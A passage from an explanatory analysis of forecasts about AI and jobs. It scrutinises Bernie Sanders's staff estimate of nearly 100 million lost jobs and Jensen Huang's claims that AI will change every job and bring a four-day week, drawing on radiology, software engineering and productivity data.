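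Employers might not need to dismiss anyone to eliminate these jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), counted 3.1 million people who quit their jobs in July. Leaving about a quarter of those jobs unfilled would eliminate 808,000 jobs a month. Layoffs would stay the same, and the harm would fall on people looking for work, including new graduates.

The rise in unemployment would depend mostly on rehiring. Suppose the labour force stays at 170 million, unemployment starts at 4%, and everyone without a job keeps looking. If displaced workers take three months to find work, the number unemployed at any time rises by three months' worth of job losses, or 2.4 million. The table shows the results after ten years.

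| What happens to displaced workers | Extra unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| All find work after three months | 2.4 million | 5.4% |
| All find work after a year | 9.7 million | 9.7% |
| One in ten never finds work, the rest take three months | 11.9 million | 11% |
| Half never find work, the rest take three months | 49.7 million | 33% |
| None find work | 97 million | 61% |

Displacement is the same in every row. In the first two rows, the economy has to create about 97 million other jobs, so low unemployment in the first row does not mean the change would be easy.

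The losses might also start slowly and double every year, from about 95,000 jobs in the first year to 48.5 million in the tenth. Rep. Foushee's office (2025) reported that employers had attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI in 2025. That is about two days of losses at the even pace, but more than half of the first year's losses on the doubling path. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services led the increase in job openings in October 2026. The evidence so far counts against an even pace, but it can't rule out much larger losses later. However, the doubling path ends with employers eliminating 4 million jobs a month, which is hard to believe.

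### Objections to the method

Fore described the estimate as "based partly on estimates generated by ChatGPT". "Partly" understates the role of GPT-4.1's ratings, which are the calculation's only evidence about what machines will be able to do. The other inputs are lists of tasks and counts of workers. A language model has no data from 2035, and the staff do not report checking its ratings against those of human experts. The ratings could be too low as well as too high, since GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and AI has improved a lot since then.

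The staff say they built on earlier research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI. But Eloundou's team used human raters as well as a language model, and asked the narrower question of whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes. They found that 46% of jobs could have more than half of their tasks affected. They measured exposure and did not predict that those jobs would disappear.

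The calculation also leaves out new jobs. The staff argue, much as Hinton does, that "artificial labor", their term for AI and robots that do the work of employees, could take the new jobs too. They write that nobody can tell a factory worker to learn to code if AI also takes the coding job. They also cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on the shortfall of new tasks since 1987. These are reasons to expect fewer new jobs than in the past, but the calculation includes none.

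The staff also didn't model costs or the speed of adoption. A robot that can prepare fast food will replace workers only if it costs less than they do and restaurant owners can fit it into their kitchens. The staff's own evidence from companies suggests slower change. JPMorgan Chase told investors it expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%, which means output per worker would rise by about 39%. Without that growth, the same productivity gain would let the bank cut 28% of the jobs, so growth saves nearly two-thirds of the jobs that would otherwise be lost. Even if the bank made another 10% cut over the next five years, the total reduction would be 19%, far below the 66% that the staff project for office clerks.

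The staff concede much of this. They write that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They present the result as one possible future, in which companies aggressively replace workers. That framing is fair, but the caveats are often left out when the estimate is cited. In a February 2026 Senate speech, printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sanders cited the estimate and called the report "well-researched", but mentioned neither ChatGPT nor the uncertainty.

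The Independent cited a much lower estimate from a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which put the share of jobs that AI could already do at just over 11%, or about 18 million. GPT-4.1's ratings covered ten years of future AI and robots, so the two estimates could both be right. In 2023, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that technology could automate activities taking up 60 to 70% of employees' time. That is much closer to the staff's 60%, but McKinsey was counting hours of work rather than jobs.

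The staff also treat exposure to automation as job loss when they cite the bank Goldman Sachs as predicting the loss of 300 million jobs worldwide. Goldman's economists wrote that AI could "expose the equivalent of" 300 million full-time jobs to automation.

### Who owns AI and who benefits

Sanders also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the 97 million estimate. The Georgetown Voice reported that he said at Georgetown that the struggle over AI is about "who controls it and who benefits from it". In *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (2025), which Fox News ran on the day of the staff report, he wrote that the richest investors want AI because it will increase their wealth and power. A company that replaces workers keeps the wages it saves, and a small number of people own most company stock. Sanders argues that those people will get most of the gains unless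 the law changes.

To support this, his staff write that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The pay figure makes the record look worse than it was. It covers only the weekly earnings of production and non-supervisory employees, so it excludes managers and employer-paid health insurance, and it falls when more people work part-time. By broader measures, pay has risen since 1973, though by less than productivity.

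Competition could also lead companies to pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices, whatever the investors' motives, but lower prices are little help to people with no income. In the 2026 article *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders added that Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older Americans, depend on contributions from workers and their employers. Job losses would therefore weaken those programmes just as more people needed help.

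The staff's main proposals are to:

- introduce a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay;
- raise the minimum wage to at least $17 an hour and extend overtime pay to every worker;
- guarantee pensions, paid holidays, 12 weeks of family and medical leave and seven sick days a year;
- make large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board;
- give company stock as severance pay to people who lose their jobs to AI;
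- provide at least $10 billion to help workers buy the businesses that employ them;
- tax robots and AI, end tax breaks that favour machines over workers, and ban companies from buying back their own stock;
- make it easier to form unions and to strike, with the aim of more than doubling union membership;
- expand unemployment insurance and require companies to report layoffs caused by automation.

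Sanders campaigned for the stock and board rules in the 2020 presidential race, before ChatGPT existed, and the case for them doesn't depend on how many jobs AI eliminates. The reporting requirement would produce some of the displacement data that the staff lacked.

### Sanders's claims in 2026

In his February speech, Sanders repeated the figure of nearly 100 million and asked where displaced workers would go "if there are no new jobs to find". His proposals then moved from protecting workers towards slowing and controlling AI. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres, according to his office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

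Sanders sometimes went further than his staff. At a rally with union leaders, he said the idea of a manufacturing job would no longer exist in ten years, according to TechRadar's *Go to hell*. His staff had projected that 61% of team assemblers would lose their jobs.

Sen. Bernie Sanders turned the ownership argument into a bill in June. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would use the votes to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders's office estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

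That is far too little to live on. Paying 340 million people $20,000 a year at the same 5% would take a fund of $136 trillion, about 19 times the proposed size. One advantage of the fund is that its payments would grow if AI companies became much more valuable by replacing workers.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

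Sanders returned to jobs on 21 September in a speech at Riverside Church in New York, published as *People Are Sick and Tired of the Status Quo* (2026). The speech was mainly about foreign policy, but he agreed with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that runaway AI is an existential threat, alongside climate change and inequality. He warned that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs", according to Puri's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'* (2026).

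Sanders had already used the phrase "tens of millions" in his Fox News article of October 2025, so his later use of it does not necessarily mean he retreated from 100 million. The phrase is easier to defend than the 100 million figure because a loss of 20 million jobs would make it true. That number is about a fifth of his staff's estimate and close to what the MIT percentage implies.

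## Huang's claim that every job will change

Jensen Huang gave a much milder forecast in an August 2025 interview on Fox Business, about a month before Sanders's staff published their estimate. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Will Actually Make Us Busier in the Future* quotes him as saying that some jobs will go away, many will be invented, and "every job will be changed as a result of AI". He also hoped for a four-day week, so the interview is probably the source of both predictions that Fortune attributed to him without saying when or where he made them.

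Every job can change whether total employment rises or falls. If AI eliminates 60 of the hypothetical town's 600 jobs and changes the other 540, the town ends up with 630 jobs if new businesses create 90, and with 560 if they create 20. Huang's claim is also very hard to disprove, because small and large changes both count. A bookkeeper's job has changed whether she uses AI only to draft emails or spends all day checking the AI's accounts.

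### From changed jobs to more jobs

Huang has also made a stronger claim, that AI will increase the number of jobs. In July 2025, he replied to Amodei's warning about white-collar work by telling Axios, "There will be more jobs" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*, 2025). In April 2026, he said that more people would be working at the end of this industrial revolution than at its beginning (Burleigh, *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever*, 2026). That prediction can be tested in principle, but he gave no date for the end, and population growth alone could make it come true. If a town grows from 1,000 adults to 1,200 while jobs rise from 600 to 620, more people are working, but the share of adults with a job falls from 60% to 52%.

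Huang's language became blunter over the summer of 2026. "People talk about AI reducing jobs—complete nonsense," he said in Taipei on 1 June, according to PC Gamer's *'People talk about AI reducing jobs, complete nonsense'* (2026). In July he also called the idea that AI could destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported. He told startup founders that "AI automates tasks away, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs* (2026). IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) reports that in September he said AI will automate tasks but "our jobs purpose remain", and called it nonsense that "all the jobs" would go.

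Huang denied different things on these occasions. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs and nothing replaced them, there would be mass unemployment and his June statement would be false, but he would still be right that AI had not destroyed half of jobs, or all of them.

The June statement is already hard to defend. Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 US jobs a month in the most affected industries, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May, employers attributed 38,579 planned job cuts to AI, more than to any other cause, the Miami Herald reported. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Goldman's estimate amounts to less than 0.1% of US employees a year. So AI seems to be eliminating some jobs, but far fewer than Hinton or Sanders fears. Huang himself says at other times that some jobs will disappear, and his position is easier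 to defend as a claim about net job change.

### The argument from tasks to employment

Huang gave his reasons at length in May 2026, in an interview at a conference of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank. The transcript, Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), and his later speeches contain an argument with four steps:

1. A job consists of many tasks that serve a purpose. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reads scans in order to help patients get well.
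2. AI automates some of the tasks, which makes an hour spent on the remaining ones more valuable.
3. The product becomes cheaper or better, so customers want more of it.
4. The extra demand creates enough work in the remaining tasks to keep employment level or raise it.

To see why the remaining tasks gain value, suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes reading each scan and ten minutes discussing it with the patient's doctor. She finishes three cases an hour. If AI takes over the reading, she finishes six, so each hour of her work helps twice as many patients. The hospital then has more reason to employ her, if it has enough patients.

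The fourth step depends on numbers that Huang does not give. For example, a firm with 100 translators might complete 1,000 documents a week at $200 each, with the translators' pay as its only cost. If AI halves the time each document takes, and the firm lowers its price to $100 but still sells 1,000 documents a week, it needs only 50 translators. To keep all 100, it must sell 2,000 documents a week, twice as many as before.

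The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each document takes half as much labour as before, so employment is multiplied by 2^ε / 2, or 2^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Documents sold per week | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,149 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
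| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 |

Employment stays level when the elasticity is exactly 1 and grows when it is higher. Huang in effect assumes that most of what people produce with AI has an elasticity above 1.

Demand must respond more strongly to price to preserve every job once the firm has to pay for the AI. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the translators' work, so that each document needs $80 of labour and $20 of AI. The price still falls by half, to $100, but the firm now needs only 40 translators for the original 1,000 documents. It would have to sell 2,500 documents to keep all 100 translators, which requires an elasticity of about 1.3. If the owner keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting the price, customers have no reason to buy more.

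### Where the argument fails

The argument gets weaker as AI gets better, because the growth in demand needed to keep employment level rises quickly as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does a share s of the labour that goes into each unit, sales have to be multiplied by 1 / (1 − s). They must double if AI does half the work, quadruple if it does three-quarters, and grow tenfold if it does nine-tenths. If AI does all of it, no increase in sales creates work for people.

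Huang accepts that machines will replace workers whose job is a single task. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in March. He has also said that call-centre work is "very likely to be highly automated", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. Hinton used call centres as his example at Georgetown, so the two men agree about an occupation that employs roughly 3 million Americans.

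At the Milken conference, Huang suggested that a restaurant receptionist who no longer has to answer the phone can look after waiting customers. That is good for the receptionist if the restaurant is short of staff, but otherwise the owner can cut a shift.

Huang also told the Milken audience that if people would never want more work done than they do now, "then I'll concede", and automation would put more and more people out of work. He thinks this is far from true, because people still have so much suffering to relieve and so many things they want to build. He is surely right about humanity as a whole, but demand for a particular service can still run out. Most people file one tax return a year, and they would not file three if the price fell by two-thirds. They would spend the savings on something else, perhaps holidays, which would create jobs in hotels. The tax preparers would then have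 to move to another industry, and Huang's assurance that a job's purpose remains would not help them much.

Even if people's wants are unlimited, AI as capable as people could do the new work too, as Hinton points out. Huang predicted in September that the world could achieve artificial general intelligence within the next few years, IANS reported. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He added that companies would still have to give the AI a purpose, relevant information and access to tools. Somebody must do that now, but an AI as capable as a person could find much of the information itself, and a few managers might be able to direct thousands of AI workers. If Huang is right about general intelligence, his argument about jobs will clearly apply to office work for only a few more years.

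### Radiology since 2016

Huang's favourite evidence is a forecast that Hinton got wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most, a deadline that passed in 2026. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

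The number of radiologists grew. The Next Web reports that Huang puts the increase at about 20%, but the published counts are lower. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number of practising US radiologists rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306. Because the population also grew, the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the increase over the past decade was about 10%. Radiology staffs at some hospitals grew much faster. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, one of the most enthusiastic users of AI in medicine, increased its radiology staff by 55% after Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

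Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that radiologists' average income also rose, reaching $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real gain was about a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a different survey that puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000. Employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists in May 2026, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days.

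AI spread through the profession at the same time, but less completely than Huang suggested when he told the Milken audience that it had reached "100 percent of radiology". Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used it at all in 2024, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still puts the share at roughly half in 2026.

In an email to Lohr in May 2025, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most medical images together within a few years. This is a reasonable correction to a forecast about what AI can do, but it doesn't justify the advice. A student choosing a career needs to know what will happen to the job, and Hinton had drawn a conclusion about the job from a forecast about one of its tasks, which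 is the error Huang accuses him of.

Huang goes further and blames such warnings for the shortage of radiologists. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that alarm about AI could also keep young people from going to college. Some medical students may have taken Hinton's advice, but there is little sign that many avoided radiology. The number of training posts rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, the number of trainees rose by 23% up to 2024, and the specialty remains one of the hardest to enter.

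### Why hospitals kept their radiologists

Part of the explanation fits Huang's first step. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI did all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each case would need 36% less labour, and hospitals would need 56% more cases to keep every radiologist busy. That is a large increase, but far smaller than if reading scans were the whole job. The share of time spent interpreting images is probably higher for radiologists who work from home and do little else.

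Law and insurance, which are separate from Huang's argument, also kept radiologists in work. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Regulators hold autonomous systems to much stricter standards than systems that assist a doctor, partly because one software fault could harm thousands of patients.

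The software was also less reliable in hospitals than in tests. Mousa notes that a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital outside its training data. Trials in the 1990s suggested that earlier computer programs helped doctors find more breast cancers, but when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from community clinics, they found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

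The best evidence that demand for scans responds to cheaper reading comes from before modern AI. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a study at Vancouver General Hospital found that radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and by 98% for CT scans, which are detailed three-dimensional images. This nearly halved the labour per CT scan. Yet no radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and doctors who could get answers sooner ordered more scans.

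AI may be having the same effect now, as Huang says, but that is much less certain. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez partly credits AI that made imaging faster and cheaper. But Americans were also getting older, and more of them were developing cancer. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) quotes the radiologist Andrew Moriarity, who says that compared with self-driving cars, healthcare AI is "much closer to 2010" than to 2026. If AI has saved radiologists little time so far, it can't have caused most of the increase in scans. A simpler account is that an ageing population needed more scans, the number of radiologists barely kept up with the population, and the shortage pushed up their pay. If so, AI's limits didn't stop radiologists from doing well, and may even have helped them.

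### What one occupation can show

The radiology case shows that a job doesn't always disappear soon after AI can do its best-known task, but one case can't show that most jobs are safe. Radiologists make up about 0.02% of US employees, and people discuss them so much because the forecast about them failed. They also have legal protection, a long training that limits competition, and patients whose insurers pay most of the bill. Call-centre workers have none of these advantages. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Machines make 94% of those decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

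Huang also uses the radiology case to discredit people who make alarming forecasts. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang said their track record is "literally horrible". Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a good reason to distrust his timetables. But it is weak evidence about what will happen if AI can do every task in a job, because nobody has yet observed that in any large profession.

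The evidence from radiology isn't final either. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that in September 2026 the German company Vara received European certification for AI that can report normal breast-screening exams without a radiologist's review. The certification covers 32 countries. Most screening exams are normal, so AI could do much of this work. If it reported 70% of exams alone, the number of exams would have to more than triple to keep the same number of people reading them. That won't happen, because health services invite women for screening at fixed intervals, whatever the exam costs.

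Radiologists who lose this work may well find plenty of other scans to read, given the shortage. The US government still projects that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. But Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", and American rules can also change.

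### Software engineers

Software engineering is a better test of Huang's argument in one respect, because no law requires a licensed person to approve most code. AI is also very good at software engineering. Huang says the number of software engineers is rising anyway. His explanation, which he gave in Taipei, is that the world's 30 million software developers earn $3 trillion a year but could produce $9 trillion worth of work with AI, so companies should want to hire more of them.

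If each engineer produces three times as much, demand for software must triple to keep all 30 million employed. If it only doubles, companies need 20 million. Huang conceded the general point when he said companies would hire fewer engineers if output were flat. But his $9 trillion figure assumes that customers will buy three times as much software at the old price. Prices normally fall when supply triples. If the elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy all the extra software but still pay $3 trillion in total. That is enough to keep 30 million engineers employed at their old pay, but gives companies no reason to hire more.

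Employment data from 2026 are less conclusive than Huang suggests. Sanders's staff used official figures that imply there were about 1.7 million software developers in the United States in 2023, but testing Huang's claim requires a later count for comparison. PC Gamer could not establish where his figure of 30 million came from, and suspected that he had based it on activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The better evidence for his claim is job advertising data from the recruitment site Indeed, which showed demand for software engineers rising in the spring, according to Ma (2026) in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*. But IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Job-Loss Fears 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) reported 107,000 job cuts in the technology industry by June.

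Neither figure measures employment. Companies advertise jobs to replace people who leave, and they sometimes advertise jobs they never fill. The count of job cuts includes recruiters and sales staff as well as engineers, and it leaves out everyone the industry hired. Together, the two figures suggest that companies still want software engineers. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the profession, but it doesn't establish that the profession is growing.

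Cheaper code might not be the reason for any rise in demand for engineers. Huang told the Milken audience that investors had put $100 billion into startups in the previous year and that this "all went to jobs". Some of it went to computing, on which AI startups spend heavily, but an investment boom on that scale would raise demand for engineers whether or not AI made them more productive. Hiring after the boom slows will be a better test of whether cheaper code increases demand.

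Another reason Huang expects more programmers is that he defines programming more broadly than most people do. Lockwood, commenting on Huang's 2026 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, quotes Huang as saying that coding is now "simply specifying" what the software should do. By that definition, an accountant who asks an AI for a program to sort invoices is a programmer. The number of programmers could then rise enormously even if companies employed fewer software engineers.

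### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia makes most of its money from the AI build-out. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter it reported in May 2026, up 85% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Data centres accounted for $75.2 billion of that. Huang can sell chips to a bank that wants to replace its clerks as well as to one that wants to expand, so his business doesn't necessarily depend on AI creating jobs. Public hostility to AI is a bigger threat to it. He told the Milken audience that his greatest concern was that frightening stories would make AI so unpopular that Americans wouldn't use it.

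Some of Huang's figures don't hold up well. His figure of 20% growth in the number of radiologists is well above what published counts show. He also said in July that manufacturing jobs had grown by about 50% in recent years, but Axios noted that US manufacturing employment was still below its post-pandemic peak.

Huang often cites the build-out as proof that AI creates jobs. In September he promised "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, including some in skilled trades (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). Even 900,000 new jobs would amount to less than 0.6% of US employment. The build-out costs about a trillion dollars a year, which is more than $1 million for each of those jobs, and many of them would end when construction did. The jobs are real, but there are far too few of them to determine whether AI raises or lowers employment overall.

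The argument about tasks and demand doesn't depend on Huang's figures or motives. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Lohr that people who predict job losses from AI often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". Hinton, who doesn't share Huang's commercial interest in selling chips, uses the same reasoning about demand when he exempts healthcare from his warning.

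## Whether AI leads to a four-day week

In the Fox Business interview on 28 August 2025, the host Liz Claman asked Huang whether "every country" would adopt a four-day week because AI had made workers so productive. Gizmodo quotes him as replying that "we are going to be busier in the future than now", because AI finishes slow work quickly and he always has more ideas waiting. He then said that four-day weeks were "probably the case" and that he was "hopeful for that day too", since people could spend more time with their families, read and travel. He didn't say when this would happen or in which countries.

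The interview produced opposite headlines. Gizmodo's was that AI would make people busier, while Lichtenberg (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will ‘probably’ bring 4-day work weeks*, led with the shorter week. Both articles report both parts of Huang's answer, but some later coverage was less accurate. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang believes a 4-day workweek is possible* (2025) presented Lichtenberg's paraphrase as a direct quotation from Huang. The headline of Burleigh's *Zoom’s CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon* lists Huang among executives who expect a three-day week soon, but he had told Claman that AI would "probably" bring a four-day week and gave no date.

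### Fewer days and more projects

Both halves of Huang's answer can be true. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours on each design and finishes two in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the time to eight hours, she can finish four designs in a 32-hour week. She is busier in the sense that she has twice as many projects to keep track of, but she works four days instead of five.

But Huang's reason for expecting people to be busier is also a reason to doubt that the week will get shorter. With AI, the engineer can produce a whole design on a Friday, when before she produced less than half of one. If her employer has more ideas than it can pursue, as Huang says most companies do, it will be keener than before for her to work on Fridays. She would have to want the day off enough to give up the pay for it, or have the bargaining power to keep the pay as well.

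By April 2026 Huang was stressing that AI makes people busier. At a Stanford panel he said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, end up "harassing you, micromanaging you, and you're busier than ever", as Burleigh reported. His description fits someone who has to check the work of several agents that run without breaks, and it doesn't suggest a four-day week.

### The same saving in hours or in jobs

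Like the hypothetical town, a firm that needs less labour can cut either hours or jobs. Suppose it employs 100 people for 40 hours a week each, and AI lets it produce the same output with 20% fewer hours. It can keep all 100 people at 32 hours, or keep 80 at 40 hours and dismiss 20.

Which of these the firm prefers depends on pay. Suppose each worker earns $30 an hour and has health insurance that costs the firm $200 a week. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

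| What the firm does | Weekly pay per worker | Jobs lost | Firm's weekly labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 100 people at 40 hours | $1,200 | | $140,000 |
| 100 people at 32 hours, same weekly pay | $1,200 | 0 | $140,000 |
| 100 people at 32 hours, same hourly pay | $960 | 0 | $116,000 |
| 80 people at 40 hours | $1,200 | 20 | $112,000 |
| 100 people at 40 hours, 25% more output | $1,200 | 0 | $140,000 |

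The four-day week that workers hope for, with no loss of pay, saves the firm nothing, and the firm still has to pay for the AI. Dismissing 20 people saves $28,000 a week. Cutting every worker's hours and pay by a fifth saves slightly less, because the firm's insurance costs depend on the number of workers rather than their hours. This gives American employers a reason to prefer fewer workers on longer weeks. Huang's argument about jobs relies on the outcome in the last row, which requires customers to buy the extra output.

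Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who studies and advocates shorter weeks, told the Senate HELP Committee in October 2025 that large productivity gains without a shorter week would "turbocharge layoffs and unemployment" (Schor, 2025, *AI’s Potential to Support Patients, Workers, Children and Families*). In a 2026 analysis, she estimated that within ten years AI could make a 32-hour week possible for 28% of US workers, or 35 million people, according to Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*. If those 35 million now work 40 hours and their employers cut jobs instead, the same saving would eliminate 7 million jobs, about 4% of the labour force. Schor's estimate doesn't settle how employers would use the gain.

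### Eleven years of productivity growth

To produce five days' output in four days, a worker has to produce 25% more per hour. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Compounded at that rate, a 25% gain would take about 11 years if none of the gain went to higher pay or profits, and about 21 years if half of it did.

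Past productivity growth could already have given Americans a much shorter week. US productivity has risen by 93.2% since 1979, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). If Americans had taken all of that as time off, a 40-hour week would have shrunk to about 21 hours, with each worker producing as much as in 1979. But they would have given up every increase in living standards since then, which few people would want. A 32-hour week would have used only about a third of the gain, and Americans still didn't get one, so a further 25% rise in productivity from AI wouldn't guarantee it.

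### Keynes's 15-hour week

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let future generations work no more than 15 hours a week. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, notes that Americans averaged 38 hours a week in 1950 and average 34 now. Keynes was about right that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, but wrong about how people would use the gains.

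Working hours had already been falling for a long time when he wrote. Schor puts the average in high-income countries at about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and 2,000 in 1970, or roughly 60 hours a week falling to 40. She argues that this helped to prevent mass unemployment during industrialisation because, with each person working a third less, far fewer displaced workers needed new jobs. If she is right, the Industrial Revolution doesn't prove that new technology avoids lasting unemployment when hours stay the same.

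The fall in the average workweek since 1950 is smaller than it looks, because the average includes part-time workers. Full-time employees still worked almost 43 hours a week in 2024, according to *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Schor cites figures showing that annual hours rose from 1,611 in 1977 to 1,861 in 2023. (She calls this a rise of 366 hours, but the difference is 250.) A likely reason for the rise is that more women now work full-time and all year.

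One explanation is that people wanted more goods and services as they grew richer. If output per hour has risen sixfold, someone could earn what a 48-hour week paid in 1930 by working eight hours a week. But they would have to live in a home of 1930 standard and do without most modern medicine. Housing near good jobs also gets more expensive as neighbours earn more.

Another explanation is that workers lost the power to demand shorter hours. Schor told Boston College that the United States led the world in reducing working time for about a century, and linked the end of that lead to the decline of unions in the 1980s and 1990s. The dates fit only partly, because the legal standard had been 40 hours since 1940 and did not fall in the 1950s and 1960s, when unions were strong.

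Schawbel, who has studied shorter weeks for seven years, thinks how companies use new tools matters more. He argues that the personal computer extended the workday into evenings and weekends, and that competition pushes employers to use saved time to produce more. In a 2018 survey he led of 3,000 employees in eight countries, 45% said they could finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions. People may overrate their own efficiency, but if they are even half right, many offices could have had a shorter week before AI.

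Schor calculates that the United States used less than 8% of its productivity gains between 1973 and 2019 to reduce working hours. Britain used 13%, and Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France used between 25% and 38%. All these countries had computers, and their people presumably wanted bigger homes too, so technology and the desire for goods can't explain the whole difference. Unions, holiday laws and taxes probably explain much of it. But even the country with the highest share took more than 60% of its gains in other forms, so Keynes would have been wrong about Europe too.

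Dividing 11 years by each of these shares gives the approximate wait if that share of the gain goes to shorter hours. The last column of the table assumes that AI doubles productivity growth.

| Share of the gain taken as shorter hours | Years to a 32-hour week at 2.1% growth | Years at 4.2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 11 | 5 |
| Half | 21 | 11 |
| 38%, the top of Schor's European range | 28 | 14 |
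| 25%, the bottom of the range for those four countries | 43 | 22 |
| 8%, slightly above the US share since 1973 | 134 | 68 |

Moving from American to German or French habits would bring the four-day week forward by more than doubling the rate of productivity growth would.

### Trials of the four-day week

Most trials follow an arrangement that Andrew Barnes, a New Zealand businessman, offered the staff of his finance company, Perpetual Guardian, in 2018. As *The Four-Day Workweek* recounts, they could work 32 hours for full pay if they got as much done as before. Researchers call this the 100-80-100 model, meaning 100% of the pay for 80% of the time and 100% of the output. Hourly pay and hourly output both rise by 25%, so the company loses nothing.

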